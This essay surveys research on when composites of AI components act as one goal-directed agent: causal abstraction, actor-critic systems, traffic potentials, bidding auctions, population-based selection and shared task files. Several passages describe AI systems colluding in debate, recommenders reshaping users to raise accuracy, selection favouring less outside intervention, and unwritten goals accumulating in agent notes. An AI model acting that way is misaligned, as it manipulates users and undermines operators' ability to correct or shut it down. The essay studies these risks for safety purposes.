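Jørgensen and colleagues count a mechanism as an agent with a certain utility function if, whatever the other mechanisms are, it responds with a policy that a rational agent with that utility function could choose. Their main standard of rationality is *best response*, which means choosing a policy with the highest expected utility while everyone else's policies stay fixed.

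Every mechanism meets this definition for a constant utility function, so Jørgensen and colleagues also define a *non-trivial agent*, whose policy must differ between at least two situations, so that it would act differently on the same observations. This requirement is fairly weak, because a mechanism that changed its policy for no purpose would still qualify, with a constant utility function. A claim of collective agency is therefore much more informative when it specifies an outcome, such as reward.

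To show that a group acts as one agent, a modeller must find a valid abstraction in which a single mechanism represents the group and is an agent. In a *strong* abstraction, every possible setting of the simple model's mechanisms must also correspond to something one could do to the detailed system. This prevents the modeller from crediting the group with responses to situations that could never arise.

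### How an actor and a critic pursue reward

Kenton and colleagues suggested that the actor-critic system has an accurate one-agent model but did not prove it. Jørgensen and colleagues proved it for a single-step version, in which an action leads to one of two states and each state brings a reward with some probability.

A machine has a red button and a blue button. Pressing red turns on a lamp 80% of the time, and pressing blue turns it on 20% of the time. A reward of 1 follows 90% of the time when the lamp is on and 10% of the time when it is off. The average reward for red is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.74, and the average for blue is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.26.

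The critic predicts the reward for each button and loses points for the squared error of its prediction. Its best predictions are the averages, 0.74 and 0.26. It gains nothing from a high reward, since a critic that correctly predicted a reward of zero would have a perfect score. The actor's utility is the critic's prediction for whichever button it presses, so it presses red. It would press red even if red never brought a reward, as long as the critic's prediction for red stayed higher.

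Now somebody swaps the rewards, so that a reward follows 90% of the time when the lamp is off and 10% of the time when it is on. The average for red falls to 0.26 and that for blue rises to 0.74.

| Situation | Prediction for red | Prediction for blue | Actor presses | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the swap | 0.74 | 0.26 | Red | 0.74 |
| After the swap, critic relearns | 0.26 | 0.74 | Blue | 0.74 |
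| After the swap, critic is frozen | 0.74 | 0.26 | Red | 0.26 |

A single agent that maximised reward would also press red before the swap and blue after it. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the actor and critic together make the same choices as such an agent for all values of the four probabilities. The critic's best prediction for an action is that action's average reward, so an actor that compares predictions makes the same choice as an agent that compares average rewards.

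The proof assumes that the critic's predictions are right for both buttons. A critic that learned only from the buttons pressed could get stuck. After the swap, it would lower its prediction for red from 0.74 to 0.26, but its old prediction for blue is also 0.26, so the two would tie. The critic would learn that blue is now better only if the machine pressed blue.

When the critic is frozen, the one-agent model predicts that the machine will switch to blue, but the machine keeps pressing red. This does not contradict the proof, because the one-agent model contains no critic and so does not cover interventions on one. But an operator may want to correct the machine by freezing or replacing a part, and would need the detailed model to do so.

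The example shows that a system can pursue an outcome that none of its parts pursues. This case is less worrying than an unplanned goal would be, because the designer scored the critic on how well it predicts reward and told the actor to follow the critic. In the terms used here, reward is an assigned goal that reaches the actor indirectly.

### Why a shared goal is not enough

The actor and the critic together act as one agent, even though they have different utility functions. Jørgensen and colleagues also give an example of two agents that have the same utility function but do not act as one.

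Suppose two warehouses each choose between an old and a new label format. Both earn 1 point if both use the old format, 2 points if both use the new one, and nothing if the formats differ. When both use the old format, if one warehouse switches alone, both drop from 1 point to 0, so neither gains by switching alone. Both using the old format is therefore a *Nash equilibrium*, a situation in which nobody can gain by changing only their own policy. Both using the new format is another.

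A single agent in charge of both warehouses would always choose the new format, so the one-agent model has only one possible result. The detailed model has two, so the abstraction is not valid.

The result changes if each warehouse chooses its format on the assumption that the other will then make its own best choice in response. Jørgensen and colleagues call this *first mover rationality*. Each warehouse now expects 2 points from choosing the new format, so both choose it and the one-agent model becomes valid. The payoffs are the same in both versions, so knowing what the parts want is not enough to determine whether they form one agent.

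### Parts that never respond

A safety engineer would like to know in advance that a composite cannot become an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues offer a first result of this kind, Proposition 16. It applies to strong abstractions and has two further conditions:

- Each part of the group has an independent mechanism, meaning that its policy stays the same whatever happens to all the other mechanisms.
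- The simple model keeps every distinction in what the group observes before it acts.

If both conditions hold, the group cannot be a non-trivial agent in the simple model.

The proof considers any two situations in the simple model. Because the abstraction is strong, somebody could create both in the detailed system. No part changes its policy between them, so the group responds to the same observation in the same way in both. This also holds in the simple model, because it keeps all the distinctions between observations. The group therefore has the same policy in every situation, so it cannot be a non-trivial agent, which needs at least two policies.

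Without the condition about observations, a fixed rule can seem to adapt. Suppose the shop's buyer never orders a product with a forecast of 1 unit and always orders one with a forecast of 4. A simple model might group both forecasts as "low". In a cold month, most low forecasts are 1, so the buyer seems to avoid products with low forecasts. In a warm month, most are 4, so the buyer seems to have started ordering those products, even though its rule is the same.

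Proposition 16 covers the red and blue machine with both the actor and the critic frozen. The machine then presses red forever, whatever the rewards. Other frozen systems can still steer towards something, because a frozen system can react to what it observes.

MacDermott and colleagues describe a mouse that sees whether the cheese is on its left or its right and always goes to the correct side. This unchanging policy gets the highest possible score for goal-directedness on a choice between two options. Yet the mouse is not a non-trivial agent under Proposition 16 if its policy is frozen, because the proposition concerns whether the mouse would adopt a different policy, while the score describes its behaviour. A guided missile with a frozen policy would also not count as a non-trivial agent, even though it would still follow its target.

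This matters for composites built from language models, which can respond to new information in their input without further training. Suppose the shop's software posts a notice in the records that it has reversed the month-end rule, and the pipeline orders different products after reading it. A modeller who counts the notice as an observation will say that the pipeline followed a fixed policy for all possible notices. Proposition 16 then applies, even though the pipeline has passed the adaptation test. Another modeller, looking at the same orders, might treat reading the notice as part of how the pipeline chooses its policy. In that case the mechanism does respond, and the proposition does not apply.

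Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that results like this one could help provide assurance about AI debate, a safety method in which AI systems argue against each other so that a judge can find the truth. Debate can fail if the debaters collude. Proposition 16 alone offers little protection against this, because two debaters with frozen policies could have learned to collude during training and could still respond to signals in each other's arguments.

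### Countries as agents

Actual groups rarely match a one-agent model exactly, so Jørgensen and colleagues also tried measuring how closely one fits. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, where each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is

$$U = a\,q - b\,q^2 - d\,Q^2$$

where $q$ is the pollution of the citizen's own country and $Q$ is the world total. The numbers $a$, $b$ and $d$ differ between citizens. Each citizen benefits from some local pollution, but the benefit eventually falls, and everyone loses from the world total. The interventions lower $a$ for individual citizens by different amounts, as a tax or a campaign might.

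The detailed model calculates the Nash equilibrium from the citizens' preferences and the voting rule. The simple model has only five agents, the countries, each with a utility function of the same form as a citizen's. Jørgensen and colleagues trained a neural network to turn changes in the citizens' preferences into changes in the countries' preferences. They trained it on 1,000 random interventions and tested it on 500 others. The baseline always predicted the pollution levels that would occur without any intervention. The errors below are average absolute errors, summed over the five countries.

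| Voting rule | Error with countries as agents | Error of the baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

A country with three citizens shows why the voting rule matters so much. If we leave out the world total, set $b$ to 1 for everyone, and let $a$ be 2, 4 and 12, the citizens' favourite levels of pollution, $a/2b$, are 1, 2 and 6.

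The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule picks the level that maximizes the citizens' total utility and uses payments so that nobody gains by lying about their preferences. Here the total is $18q - 3q^2$, which is highest at $q = 3$. This total has the same form as one citizen's utility, so the country behaves exactly like a single person whose favourite level is 3. This also holds for any number of citizens and with the world total included. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore knew before the simulation that the one-agent model was exact for this rule, and the remaining error came from training the network.

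Median voting picks the middle favourite, which is 2. If a campaign lowers the highest favourite from 6 to 3, the median stays at 2, whereas the level under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves falls from 3 to 2. Under median voting, the country behaves like its middle citizen, but an intervention can change who that is, so one utility function is not guaranteed to fit every case. The simulated countries had between 99 and 412 citizens with fairly similar preferences. The median probably moves smoothly in such populations, which would explain the good fit.

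Under a random dictator, the level is 1, 2 or 6, depending on who is drawn. The network received the changes in preferences but not the names of the dictators, so even a perfect network would often have been far off. It did slightly worse than the baseline, probably because it learned chance patterns from the draws in its training data. In any single round, the country maximises the dictator's utility function, but it has no preference that lasts from one round to the next.

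The contrast between the rules is informative, but the low errors are weaker evidence of collective agency than they seem. For any five pollution levels, some set of country preferences makes those levels the equilibrium. The network could therefore reproduce any result by outputting suitable preferences, whether or not the countries behaved like agents. It also received the changes for all 1,000 citizens at once, so it could adjust one country's preferences in response to a campaign in another. Much of the improvement over the baseline may show only that the citizens' preferences predict the vote.

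A harder test would set each country's preferences from its own citizens alone, then test whether the model could predict how the country reacts to its neighbours without further adjustment. Jørgensen and colleagues come close to this in one step of their study, where they changed preferences only in the other countries and estimated how strongly each country reacted to the world total. They recovered the true values under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves, but under median voting there are no true values to check the estimates against.

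### What the framework leaves out

The network's freedom in the voting study is part of a wider problem. Jørgensen and colleagues put few general limits on $\omega$, the translation between interventions, because they think further limits should depend on the application. Beckers and Halpern had objected to earlier definitions partly because choosing this translation separately can hide important differences between two models, and they proposed deriving it from $\tau$.

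Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, a sufficiently flexible translation can match any neural network to any algorithm. In one experiment, they used untrained language models with random weights. With a flexible translation, the models appeared to implement an algorithm for working out which person in a sentence receives something, and the match under interventions was 100%. The theorem does not carry over directly to groups of agents, but it is a good reason to be suspicious when a one-agent model fits only after a complicated translation. For the shop, a simple translation chosen before the test would be more convincing than a neural network trained to make the pipeline look like one agent.

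The definition of a valid abstraction also requires an exact match, which no real composite is likely to provide. Jørgensen and colleagues let the approximate standard depend on the application. In the voting study, they used the average error over random interventions. An operator worried about whether the system can be corrected would need a stricter standard, because a one-agent model could be accurate for a thousand small changes in price and still be wrong about what happens when somebody tries to switch the system off.

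Best response may be a poor description of AI systems too. Copies of one model could reason about each other in ways that separate people cannot, and agents that can read each other's code or parameters have more options still. The framework allows other standards of rationality, including approximate ones, but the paper explores only first mover rationality in detail. Its models also describe equilibria, so they cannot represent a group whose members keep changing their policies in response to one another and never settle.

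Jørgensen and colleagues propose using the framework to look for unintended goals in groups of language models, but they did not test any such group. Anyone doing so would first have to decide which parts to combine, which interventions to try and what counts as a rational response. Jørgensen and colleagues also call for a theory that predicts when collective agents will emerge. Proposition 16 is only a first step towards that theory.

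The actor-critic proof covers a machine that acts once and receives its reward immediately. The machine's parts have no later steps to ignore, so the proof cannot show how short-sighted parts would give up something now for a distant outcome.

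## How can parts that look one step ahead make a whole that pursues a distant outcome?

Suppose a system can earn 3 points now, or nothing now and 10 points on the next step. An agent that counted both steps would wait for the 10, but a part that counts only its own step takes the 3. The whole system can wait only if something other than a part's foresight lets the 10 points affect the first choice.

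Parts that look one step ahead can form a whole that pursues a distant outcome through payments between the parts, selection among whole systems, or a memory that outlasts each part's work. A simpler arrangement, known as a potential, cannot make a system wait, but it can lead parts to an outcome that none of them considers.

### Traffic on two roads

Every morning many drivers travel between the same two towns, and each picks the quicker of two roads. The old road always takes one hour. The new road takes $x$ hours, where $x$ is the share of drivers on it, so it takes six minutes with a tenth of the traffic and an hour with all of it. *Routing Games* (Roughgarden, 2007) analyses this example, which comes from the economist Arthur Pigou.

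The new road is quicker as long as anyone remains on the old one. Drivers keep switching until $x = 1$, and then everyone's trip takes an hour. If half of them had stayed on the old road, the other half would have needed 30 minutes, and the average trip would have been 45 minutes.

So the traffic doesn't settle where the average trip is shortest. It does settle at the lowest point of a different quantity:

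$$\Phi(x) = \frac{x^2}{2} + 1 - x$$

As drivers move to the new road, $\Phi$ changes at the rate $x - 1$, the new road's time minus the old road's. At $x = 0.4$, for example, a driver who switches saves 0.6 hours, and $\Phi$ falls at a rate of 0.6. Every switch that saves a driver time therefore lowers $\Phi$. $\Phi$ is 0.625 when the traffic splits evenly and reaches its minimum of 0.5 when everyone is on the new road.

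The average trip takes $x^2 + 1 - x$ hours, which differs from $\Phi$ only in the factor of one half. The difference arises because drivers ignore the delay they cause others when choosing a road. One more driver on the new road spends $x$ hours there and adds a total of $x$ hours to everyone else's trips.

The game theorists Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley gave the general definition in 1996. In an exact *potential game*, there is a single function $\Phi$ such that, whenever one player $i$ changes their action and the others keep theirs,

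$$u_i(\text{after}) - u_i(\text{before}) = \Phi(\text{after}) - \Phi(\text{before})$$

where $u_i$ is that player's own payoff. (With travel times, where lower is better, costs take the place of payoffs.) If there are finitely many choices, players who improve one at a time can never go round in a circle, because every improvement moves $\Phi$ in the same direction. They must eventually stop at a Nash equilibrium, even if none of them has heard of $\Phi$.

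In the road example, the outcome is set by how each road's travel time depends on traffic, and a planner can change that outcome with a toll. If each driver on the new road pays a toll equivalent to $x$ hours, which is the delay they cause others, the road costs each driver $2x$ hours in total. Drivers then stop switching to it at $x = 1/2$, which minimises the average trip time, $x^2 + 1 - x$. The planner has given the network a goal without making the drivers any less selfish.

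Without a toll, traffic can minimise a quantity that no planner would choose to minimise. Roughgarden illustrates this with Braess's paradox. In his example, a network has two routes, each with one road that always takes an hour and one that takes $x$ hours, where $x$ is the fraction of traffic using it. Traffic splits evenly and each trip takes 90 minutes. Then the authorities build a link between the midpoints of the routes that takes no time to cross. Every driver now uses both of the congestible roads, and each trip takes two hours. Calculating the potential for both cases shows that it falls from 1.25 to 1, so the only measure that the traffic reliably lowers improves even though every trip takes longer.

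The adaptation test can't distinguish a goal of the network from the drivers' own goals. The network's behaviour lowers the potential, a quantity that nobody chose, and the potential is a compact way to predict where the traffic will settle. But it consists entirely of the drivers' own travel times, so nobody can change what lowers it while leaving those travel times alone.

A potential also doesn't enable parts to accept a loss now for a gain later. Roughgarden discusses a triangular network with four drivers, each of whom has a direct road and a detour. Their total travel time is 4 if they all go direct and 10 if they all take the detour, but once they are all on the detour, no driver gains by being the first to switch. The two warehouses in the previous section can get stuck with the old label format for a similar reason. Parts that improve only their own position, one at a time, may stop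 well short of the best value of $\Phi$.

### Auctions between steps

In *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020) get short-sighted parts to work toward delayed rewards by having them trade with one another. At each step, the parts bid in an auction for the right to act. The winner changes the state of the system, collects any reward and sells the new state in the next auction. Its score is the reward plus the resale income, minus the price it paid. Nothing that happens after the sale affects that score, so the part doesn't need to look further ahead.

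The idea goes back to John Holland's "bucket brigade" of 1985, in which each winning bidder paid its bid to the winner of the previous step. Chang and colleagues added a proof that, with suitable auctions, the best behaviour for the whole system is an equilibrium among the bidders.

They use second-price auctions, also called Vickrey auctions, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. The winner's bid doesn't set the price, so a bidder can do no better than to bid exactly what winning is worth to it. Bidding more risks winning at a price above that value, and bidding less risks losing when the price would have been below it.

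For example, suppose a system can earn 3 points now or 10 points later, and it has three kinds of bidder. A taker can collect the 3 points, which ends the run. A mover can take the system to the next state, which earns nothing, and a finisher can then collect the 10 points. There are two copies of each bidder, later points count in full, and a seller receives exactly what the next winner pays.

The calculation works backward from the last step. Collecting the 10 points is worth 10 to each finisher, so both bid 10, and the winner pays the second-highest bid, which is also 10. The mover can therefore sell its state for 10, so the first state is worth 10 to each mover. Both movers bid 10 and the takers bid 3, so a mover wins and the system waits.

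| Copies of each bidder | Later reward | Finisher's bid | Mover's bid | Taker's bid | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 10 | 10 | 10 | 3 | Waits and gets 10 |
| One | 10 | 10 | 0 | 3 | Takes 3 |
| Two | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | Takes 3 |

With two copies of each bidder, all of them break even. The finisher pays 10 to collect 10, and the mover pays 10 for a state it sells for 10. No bidder's score shows that the system has done better than the 3 points it could have had.

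When there is only one finisher, nobody bids against it, so the second-highest bid is 0. The finisher pays nothing for the state, and the mover receives nothing for producing it. The mover then has no reason to bid more than 0, and the taker wins. The parts have the same abilities as before, and the 10 points are still available one step away, but without competition between finishers, the price of the state no longer reflects that later reward.

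Now suppose there are two copies again, but the later reward drops from 10 to 2. The finishers learn this first and lower their bids to 2. A mover that still pays 10 for the first state can sell the next one for only 2, so it loses 8 points and learns to bid 2 as well. Then a taker wins. The change affects earlier bids one sale at a time, so in a longer chain it would take more rounds to reach the first decision.

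Prices can also lead the system to a worse outcome. In the plain version of these auctions, the seller receives the highest bid, although the next winner pays only the second-highest. A lone finisher can then bid 50 for a state worth 2 and pay nothing. The mover receives 50 and learns to bid 50, so the system passes up 3 points to get 2. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble. An observer who saw only the sequences of events might conclude that the system was pursuing the later state for its own sake, when it was responding to an inflated price.

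Chang and colleagues tested the scheme with small neural networks that learned what to bid. In one test, the only reward was 0.8 at the far end of a row of positions. Systems with one copy of each bidder failed to find the best route. When the seller received what the buyer paid, these systems' bids shrank to almost nothing from the reward back to the start. With two copies of each bidder, the version with this payment rule came closest to the correct bids and learned fastest.

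In another test, a system could move back and forth between two states for 0.5 points per step or stay in one of them for 0.3. Systems with only one copy of each bidder got stuck collecting 0.3. Only one bidder had a use for the other state, so that state's resale price was 0 and no bidder gained by moving the system there. Adding copies led to a better result.

A further experiment resembles the adaptation test. The parts had three ready-made skills: opening a red door, walking to a green square and walking to a blue square. The researchers first rewarded only reaching the green square, then moved the reward to the blue one. The trading system adjusted faster than a single learner that chose among the same three skills. In both tasks, the part that opened the door never received a reward directly and earned all its income by selling the open door to whichever part came next.

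These results show that trading *can* produce farsighted behaviour, but the proof establishes only that bidding the true value is an equilibrium, and other equilibria exist. If there are two bidders, and winning is worth 1 to the first and 2 to the second, then bids of 100 and 0 are also an equilibrium. The first bidder wins and pays nothing, and the second would have to pay 100 to win.

The same arrangement would make the shop's buyer turn down the bulk deal that saves 10 dollars tonight and adds 15 dollars of storage costs tomorrow. Suppose tonight's buyer has to sell the shop's stock position to tomorrow's buyer, and at least two versions of tomorrow's buyer compete for it. They bid 15 dollars less for a full storeroom, so tonight's buyer, still considering only its own account, would lose 5 dollars on the deal and declines it.

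The reward at the end represents the distant outcome in this system, and prices carry that reward back to earlier steps, much as the critic's predictions carried reward to the actor. Whoever sets the reward has therefore assigned the goal, and the connections between the parts provide only the foresight.

### Keeping the learners that did well

A system can also end up pursuing later results because somebody kept the versions that produced them. In machine learning, this selection often happens in an outer loop around ordinary training. The inner loop adjusts each learner step by step, while the outer loop periodically compares several learners and copies the better ones.

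*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested whether an outer loop could make short-sighted learners behave as if they cared about the future. Each learner played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its past self. At every step it cooperated or defected, and its reward depended on both that choice and its previous one.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
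|---|---|---|
| Defected on the last step | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated on the last step | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the current reward and takes 1 away from the next. A learner that always defects therefore gets −0.5 per step, and one that always cooperates gets 0. The researchers trained every learner with a discount factor of 0, so the inner loop rewarded only the current step. Such a learner should defect, and nearly all of them did when there was no outer loop.

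The outer loop was population-based training, a common method for tuning learners. After a fixed number of steps, it scored each learner on its reward at the last step, then replaced the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20%, including what they had learned. Krueger and colleagues used populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 learners.

The learners often cooperated when the population was large and the outer loop acted at short intervals. The inner loop still pushed each one towards defection, but the outer loop kept copying cooperators because a learner that had been cooperating for a while scored 0, while a steady defector scored −0.5. A larger population was more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner to copy, and a shorter interval gave the outer loop more chances to act.

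This happens partly because the outer loop looks further ahead than the inner one. But cooperation also appeared when the interval was a single step and the outer loop looked no further ahead than the inner one. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection was responding to a correlation. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated a moment ago, so it tends to be receiving the benefit.

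They looked for each effect separately. To isolate the longer view, they used a different outer loop, which adjusted the learners to raise their total reward over the interval. Cooperation then appeared only when the interval was longer than one step. To isolate the correlation, they dropped the outer loop and used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards. With a discount factor of 0, 10 of 30 learners still learned to cooperate most of the time. These learners were given one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and began as if they had just cooperated. Without a start of that kind, the learners always ended up defecting.

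Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy they call context swapping, which moves every learner to a different copy of the game after each step. A learner that cooperates gives up 0.5, and the benefit goes to whichever learner arrives next. Cooperation no longer improves a learner's score relative to the others, so the outer loop stops favouring it. In these games, swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without an outer loop. The main exception was with 10 learners and an interval of one step, where up to 20% of actions were still cooperative.

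The result was less reassuring in a simulated news service, where twenty recommenders learned to predict which article a user would click on. Showing an article to one type of user made that type more interested in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. A recommender could therefore become more accurate either by getting better at prediction or by ending up with more predictable users. The researchers selected recommenders for accuracy every 10 steps and compared the results with those of ordinary training over 20 trials.

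With selection, the recommenders became accurate sooner, but the users' interests drifted faster and further. The mix of users also changed faster, and after a few hundred steps a single type of user typically made up almost the whole audience. At equal accuracy, users changed more with selection than without it, but only when the recommenders were right more than 60% of the time. Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the changes. Krueger and colleagues think it is poorly suited to this setting because the copies of the audience become different from one another, so what works in one may fail in another.

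The simulation assumes that recommendations change users, so it cannot show how strongly real recommendations do. It adds an example in which the operator chose accuracy as the measure, and selection strengthened a way of raising accuracy that the operator had not asked for.

These experiments all selected among single learners. The reasoning doesn't depend on that, but applying it to composites is an inference. For example, a chain might have a hundred shops, each with its own version of the ordering pipeline. Every quarter, head office replaces the prompts of the twenty least profitable shops with those of the twenty most profitable, though no part of any pipeline is scored on quarterly profit.

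Suppose most shops make 100 dollars a day. In one of them, the forecaster's prompt happens to make it round its predictions up. Keeping the shelves fuller costs an extra 5 dollars each day but brings in an extra 8 dollars the next day, from customers who have learned that the shop rarely runs out. From the second day on, this shop makes 103 dollars a day, so its prompts spread through the chain. The forecaster still doesn't value loyal customers, and its predictions may even score worse.

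Head office could copy the remedy by moving each set of prompts to a different shop every night. The set that rounds up would then pay the 5 dollars, but another set would receive the 8. The set that rounds up would fall 5 dollars a day behind the sets around it and stop spreading. Swapping would also remove a habit that was good for the chain, since it prevents useful investments in the future along with harmful ones.

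Here the distant outcome is encoded first in head office's measure and then in the prompts that survive. That outcome is an assigned goal to the extent that head office wanted profit. But selection favours anything that raises the measure, which might include driving away customers with unpredictable habits or losing less time to outside intervention. The effects also remain after selection stops. The chain would then keep rounding up its forecasts even if customers no longer responded, because nothing would replace its prompts.

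Developers may soon apply this kind of pressure to teams of AI agents. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) notes that many multi-agent systems rely mostly on elaborate prompts, and expects developers to train agents to cooperate instead. If they score a team on its joint result during training, testing each agent on its own task will reveal less about what the training has favoured.

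### A shared task file

Many current AI systems pursue long projects more simply, by writing down what remains to be done. In early 2026, sixteen copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler, a program that turns code in the C programming language into instructions a computer can run. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how the work continued through nearly 2,000 separate sessions over two weeks.

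Each session started in a fresh workspace with no memory of earlier sessions. It read a prompt that described the overall problem, along with notes and progress files from previous sessions. It then chose a task and claimed it by adding a small text file to a shared folder. If two sessions claimed the same task, the system that stored the code forced the later one to pick another. After doing the work, the session merged its changes into the shared code and deleted its claim. A simple loop then started the next session.

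No agent was in charge. According to Carlini, a session usually took up the "next most obvious" problem, and when it got stuck it often kept a list of failed approaches and remaining tasks. Together, the sessions produced a 100,000-line compiler that could build a working version of the Linux operating system for three types of processor, which was more than any single session could have planned or remembered.

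The distant outcome was written in the prompt, and the tests determined what counted as progress towards it. Carlini put most of his effort into those tests and the surrounding tools, because a flawed test would lead the agents to solve "the wrong problem". When new features kept breaking old ones near the end, he added stricter automatic checks that stopped this. The goal was assigned, and unusually visible. Somebody could have pointed the same sessions at a different project by changing the prompt and the tests.

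Like the agents in the Fermat project, though, these sessions were not very short-sighted, and they were prompted to keep going until the result was perfect. A stricter design would give each session one small item and no instruction about the whole. AI Engineer (2026), a conference series, describes an Anthropic method from November 2025 that comes closer to this. If the request is to build a copy of the messaging service Slack, for example, the first session writes a progress file and a list of features, each marked as passing or failing its tests.

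Suppose every later session picks one failing feature, makes it pass, updates its mark and stops. No session needs to know what the finished product is for. The list still moves steadily towards completion, and if someone breaks a finished feature and its mark returns to "failing", a later session will repair it. The system recovers from disturbances because the list holds the target and the parts repeatedly compare the product with it. Without the list, each session would be just as capable, but nothing would connect its work to the next session's.

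The Fermat project offers some evidence that this kind of memory matters. Martin reports that in the earlier version of the project, the first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the work and stopped cooperating effectively. The team then moved to a platform with a shared graph that linked each statement to the smaller statements needed to prove it. Any agent could ask which unproved pieces were ready to work on, and the problem went away. The platform also kept each proof in a separate file, so the graph may not be the only reason for the improvement.

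Agents can share a target and still duplicate each other's work. When Carlini's agents began to compile the core of Linux, they treated it as one giant task. All sixteen hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes, so adding agents didn't help. He solved this by compiling most of the files, chosen at random, with an established compiler and the rest with the new one. Different agents then ran into different bugs.

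Engineers choose short sessions partly to make up for weaknesses in particular models, and newer models may not have those weaknesses. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to finish tasks too early as it neared the limit on how much text it could handle at once. Anthropic's engineers responded by clearing that text at intervals, but they warn that such design choices go out of date as models improve. A composite may therefore stop being made of short-sighted parts just because its operator installs a newer model and lets it run longer.

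Memory can also carry a goal that no operator wrote, because the parts write to it too. Suppose the shop's reviewer can add notes for later calls. In March it writes that garden lamps sold badly and the shop had to return them. In May another call reads this and adds, "Be careful with products that have erratic sales." By September, after several more calls have shortened and combined the notes, the file contains the line "Keep the range small." Each call reasonably summarized what it had read, and none planned the result. But later calls treat the line as an instruction, and the buyer and reviewer may find new ways to follow it if the old ones stop working.

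Carlini reports nothing like this, and the compiler's tests would have made it difficult because they kept checking the work against a standard outside the agents' notes. The shop's owner could test for such a goal by deleting the line and watching the orders. If the range grows again, the goal was in the note. If the calls write a similar line within a few weeks, the note was only a product of the log and the rules, and the owner has to examine those.

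## When does no single goal describe the whole?

The composites in the previous section pursued distant outcomes because something linked their parts' choices, such as a resale price or a shared set of tests. Many composites have no such link, or have several that conflict. Drexler argues that nobody should expect a composite to act as one agent merely because its parts are rational and highly capable.

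Drexler disputes a common argument in AI safety, which holds that very capable systems will choose rationally and that rational agents maximise a utility function, so a group of such systems will amount to one large agent that does the same. He calls the case for this conclusion "extraordinarily weak".

### What rationality requires of a part

The line of thought starts from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between lotteries, where a lottery gives each possible outcome some probability. As Thornley (2023) explains in *There are no coherence theorems*, an agent's choices maximise the expected value of some utility function if and only if its preferences meet four conditions:

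- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it still prefers X after someone mixes both with the same chance of Z.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse.

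These conditions barely constrain a typical service. Drexler points out that a system meets them if it never acts or if it values all outcomes equally. A system that acts only once also meets them, because a single choice can't conflict with another. A translation program turns one text into another, and more knowledge improves its translations without giving it any plans. Drexler also imagines a car that steers with the help of a superhuman model of what people would approve of, but whose task still ends when it reaches the destination its passenger chose.

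So a part can be highly capable and perfectly rational without having a goal beyond its task. The shop's forecaster could predict lamp sales better than any human and still have no preference about the size of the range. But this doesn't tell us whether the whole system has a goal. A pipeline that places orders every evening for years makes thousands of choices, which can conflict or fit together. The actor and the critic in the button machine had very simple jobs, and the machine as a whole still pursued reward.

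### From several scores to one

Drexler says there is no standard way to add up the parts' utilities to find the whole system's goal. Multiplying an agent's utility function by ten doesn't change its choices, so the size of the numbers has no meaning outside that agent. The shop's forecaster loses points for each unit of error, and the shop's buyer loses points for each dollar spent. If the owner counts the errors in boxes of twelve instead, the forecaster behaves as before, but the sum of the two scores may favour a different purchase order.

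So the parts' scores don't determine a goal for the whole. The whole may still get one from the rules that connect the parts. In the voting simulation, the same kind of citizens looked like a single agent under one voting rule but not under another.

Drexler also draws on game theory, where rational agents can reach a result that is worse for all of them than another available result. Braess's paradox in the previous section is an example, since every trip took longer after the new link opened. A single agent planning all the trips to save time would never use the link.

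However, the traffic still minimised another quantity, the potential. The example rules out the good of the system's parts, a natural candidate for its goal, but leaves other candidates open.

### Rivals, critics and outsiders

Some parts are useful because they disagree. One service can propose a plan while another earns points for finding flaws in it. A client who wants a sound plan benefits from this conflict and would lose that benefit if the two services merged. Drexler adds that a fixed function can't negotiate or adjust its behaviour to suit another agent's purpose, so such parts can't form a pact while they work. This is more reassuring for a translation program than for language models, as the case of AI debate showed.

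But a system can have a goal even when its parts are rivals. Drexler mentions generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another tries to distinguish them from real ones. In the original version, whatever one network gains the other loses, so the sum of their scores is constant and can't be used as a utility function to predict what the pair will do. Yet training drives the pair towards realistic images, as the designer wanted. The bidders in the previous section's auctions were also rivals, and their competition allowed the system to wait for the larger reward. Drexler's statement that systems of competing services "cannot usefully be regarded as unitary agents" is therefore too strong.

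Drexler considers another objection even more fundamental. Someone who deals with a group of agents can talk to one of them or to its competitor. For example, the shop's owner could send a doubtful order to a second reviewer without the buyer knowing. A model that treats the group as one agent can't represent this option, so Drexler concludes that it differs in structure from a model of several agents.

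Drexler's objection shows that a one-agent model leaves something out, but the group may still have a goal. A one-agent model of a company has the same limitation. Economists can predict the company's prices by assuming that it maximises profit, even though a journalist can talk to its accountant behind the director's back. In the terms of causal abstraction, the model may be valid for changes in the market and invalid for interventions on a single employee. The objection still matters for safety, because an operator could use the omitted interventions to check one part against another.

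These arguments show that a composite need not be one agent, but they don't rule it out. Drexler accepts that services can be combined into a single general agent. He also notes that evolution produced powerful agents from simpler ancestors, and concludes that agents could emerge unintentionally from AI services as well. He expects harmful interactions between services to be routine, which would give researchers experience with the problem before the systems became extremely powerful.

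### A vote that goes round in circles

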